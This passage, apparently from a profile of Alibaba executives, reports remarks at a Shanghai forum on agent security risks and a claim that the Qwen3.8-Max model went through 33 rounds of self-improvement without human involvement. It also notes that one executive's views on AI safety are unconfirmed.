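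At the Shanghai forum, An's colleague Zhu Jianyue, who runs Alibaba Cloud's security products, cited a forecast by the research company Gartner that nearly 40 per cent of agent projects would fail because of poorly managed security risks. Zhu, who was presenting a product for securing agents, called an unsecured agent a time bomb. At the September conference, Wu said Alibaba's route to superintelligence was models that improve themselves, and Li reported that Qwen3.8-Max had gone through 33 rounds of improvement in just over a month without human involvement.

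An's views on self-improving models, AI safety and regulation are unconfirmed. The two newspaper reports from 2026 do not mention these subjects, but they are too brief for that to mean much. The Chinese text of the 2025 speech is longer and covers hiring, pricing and the history of neural networks, but it does not discuss what should happen when a model causes harm.
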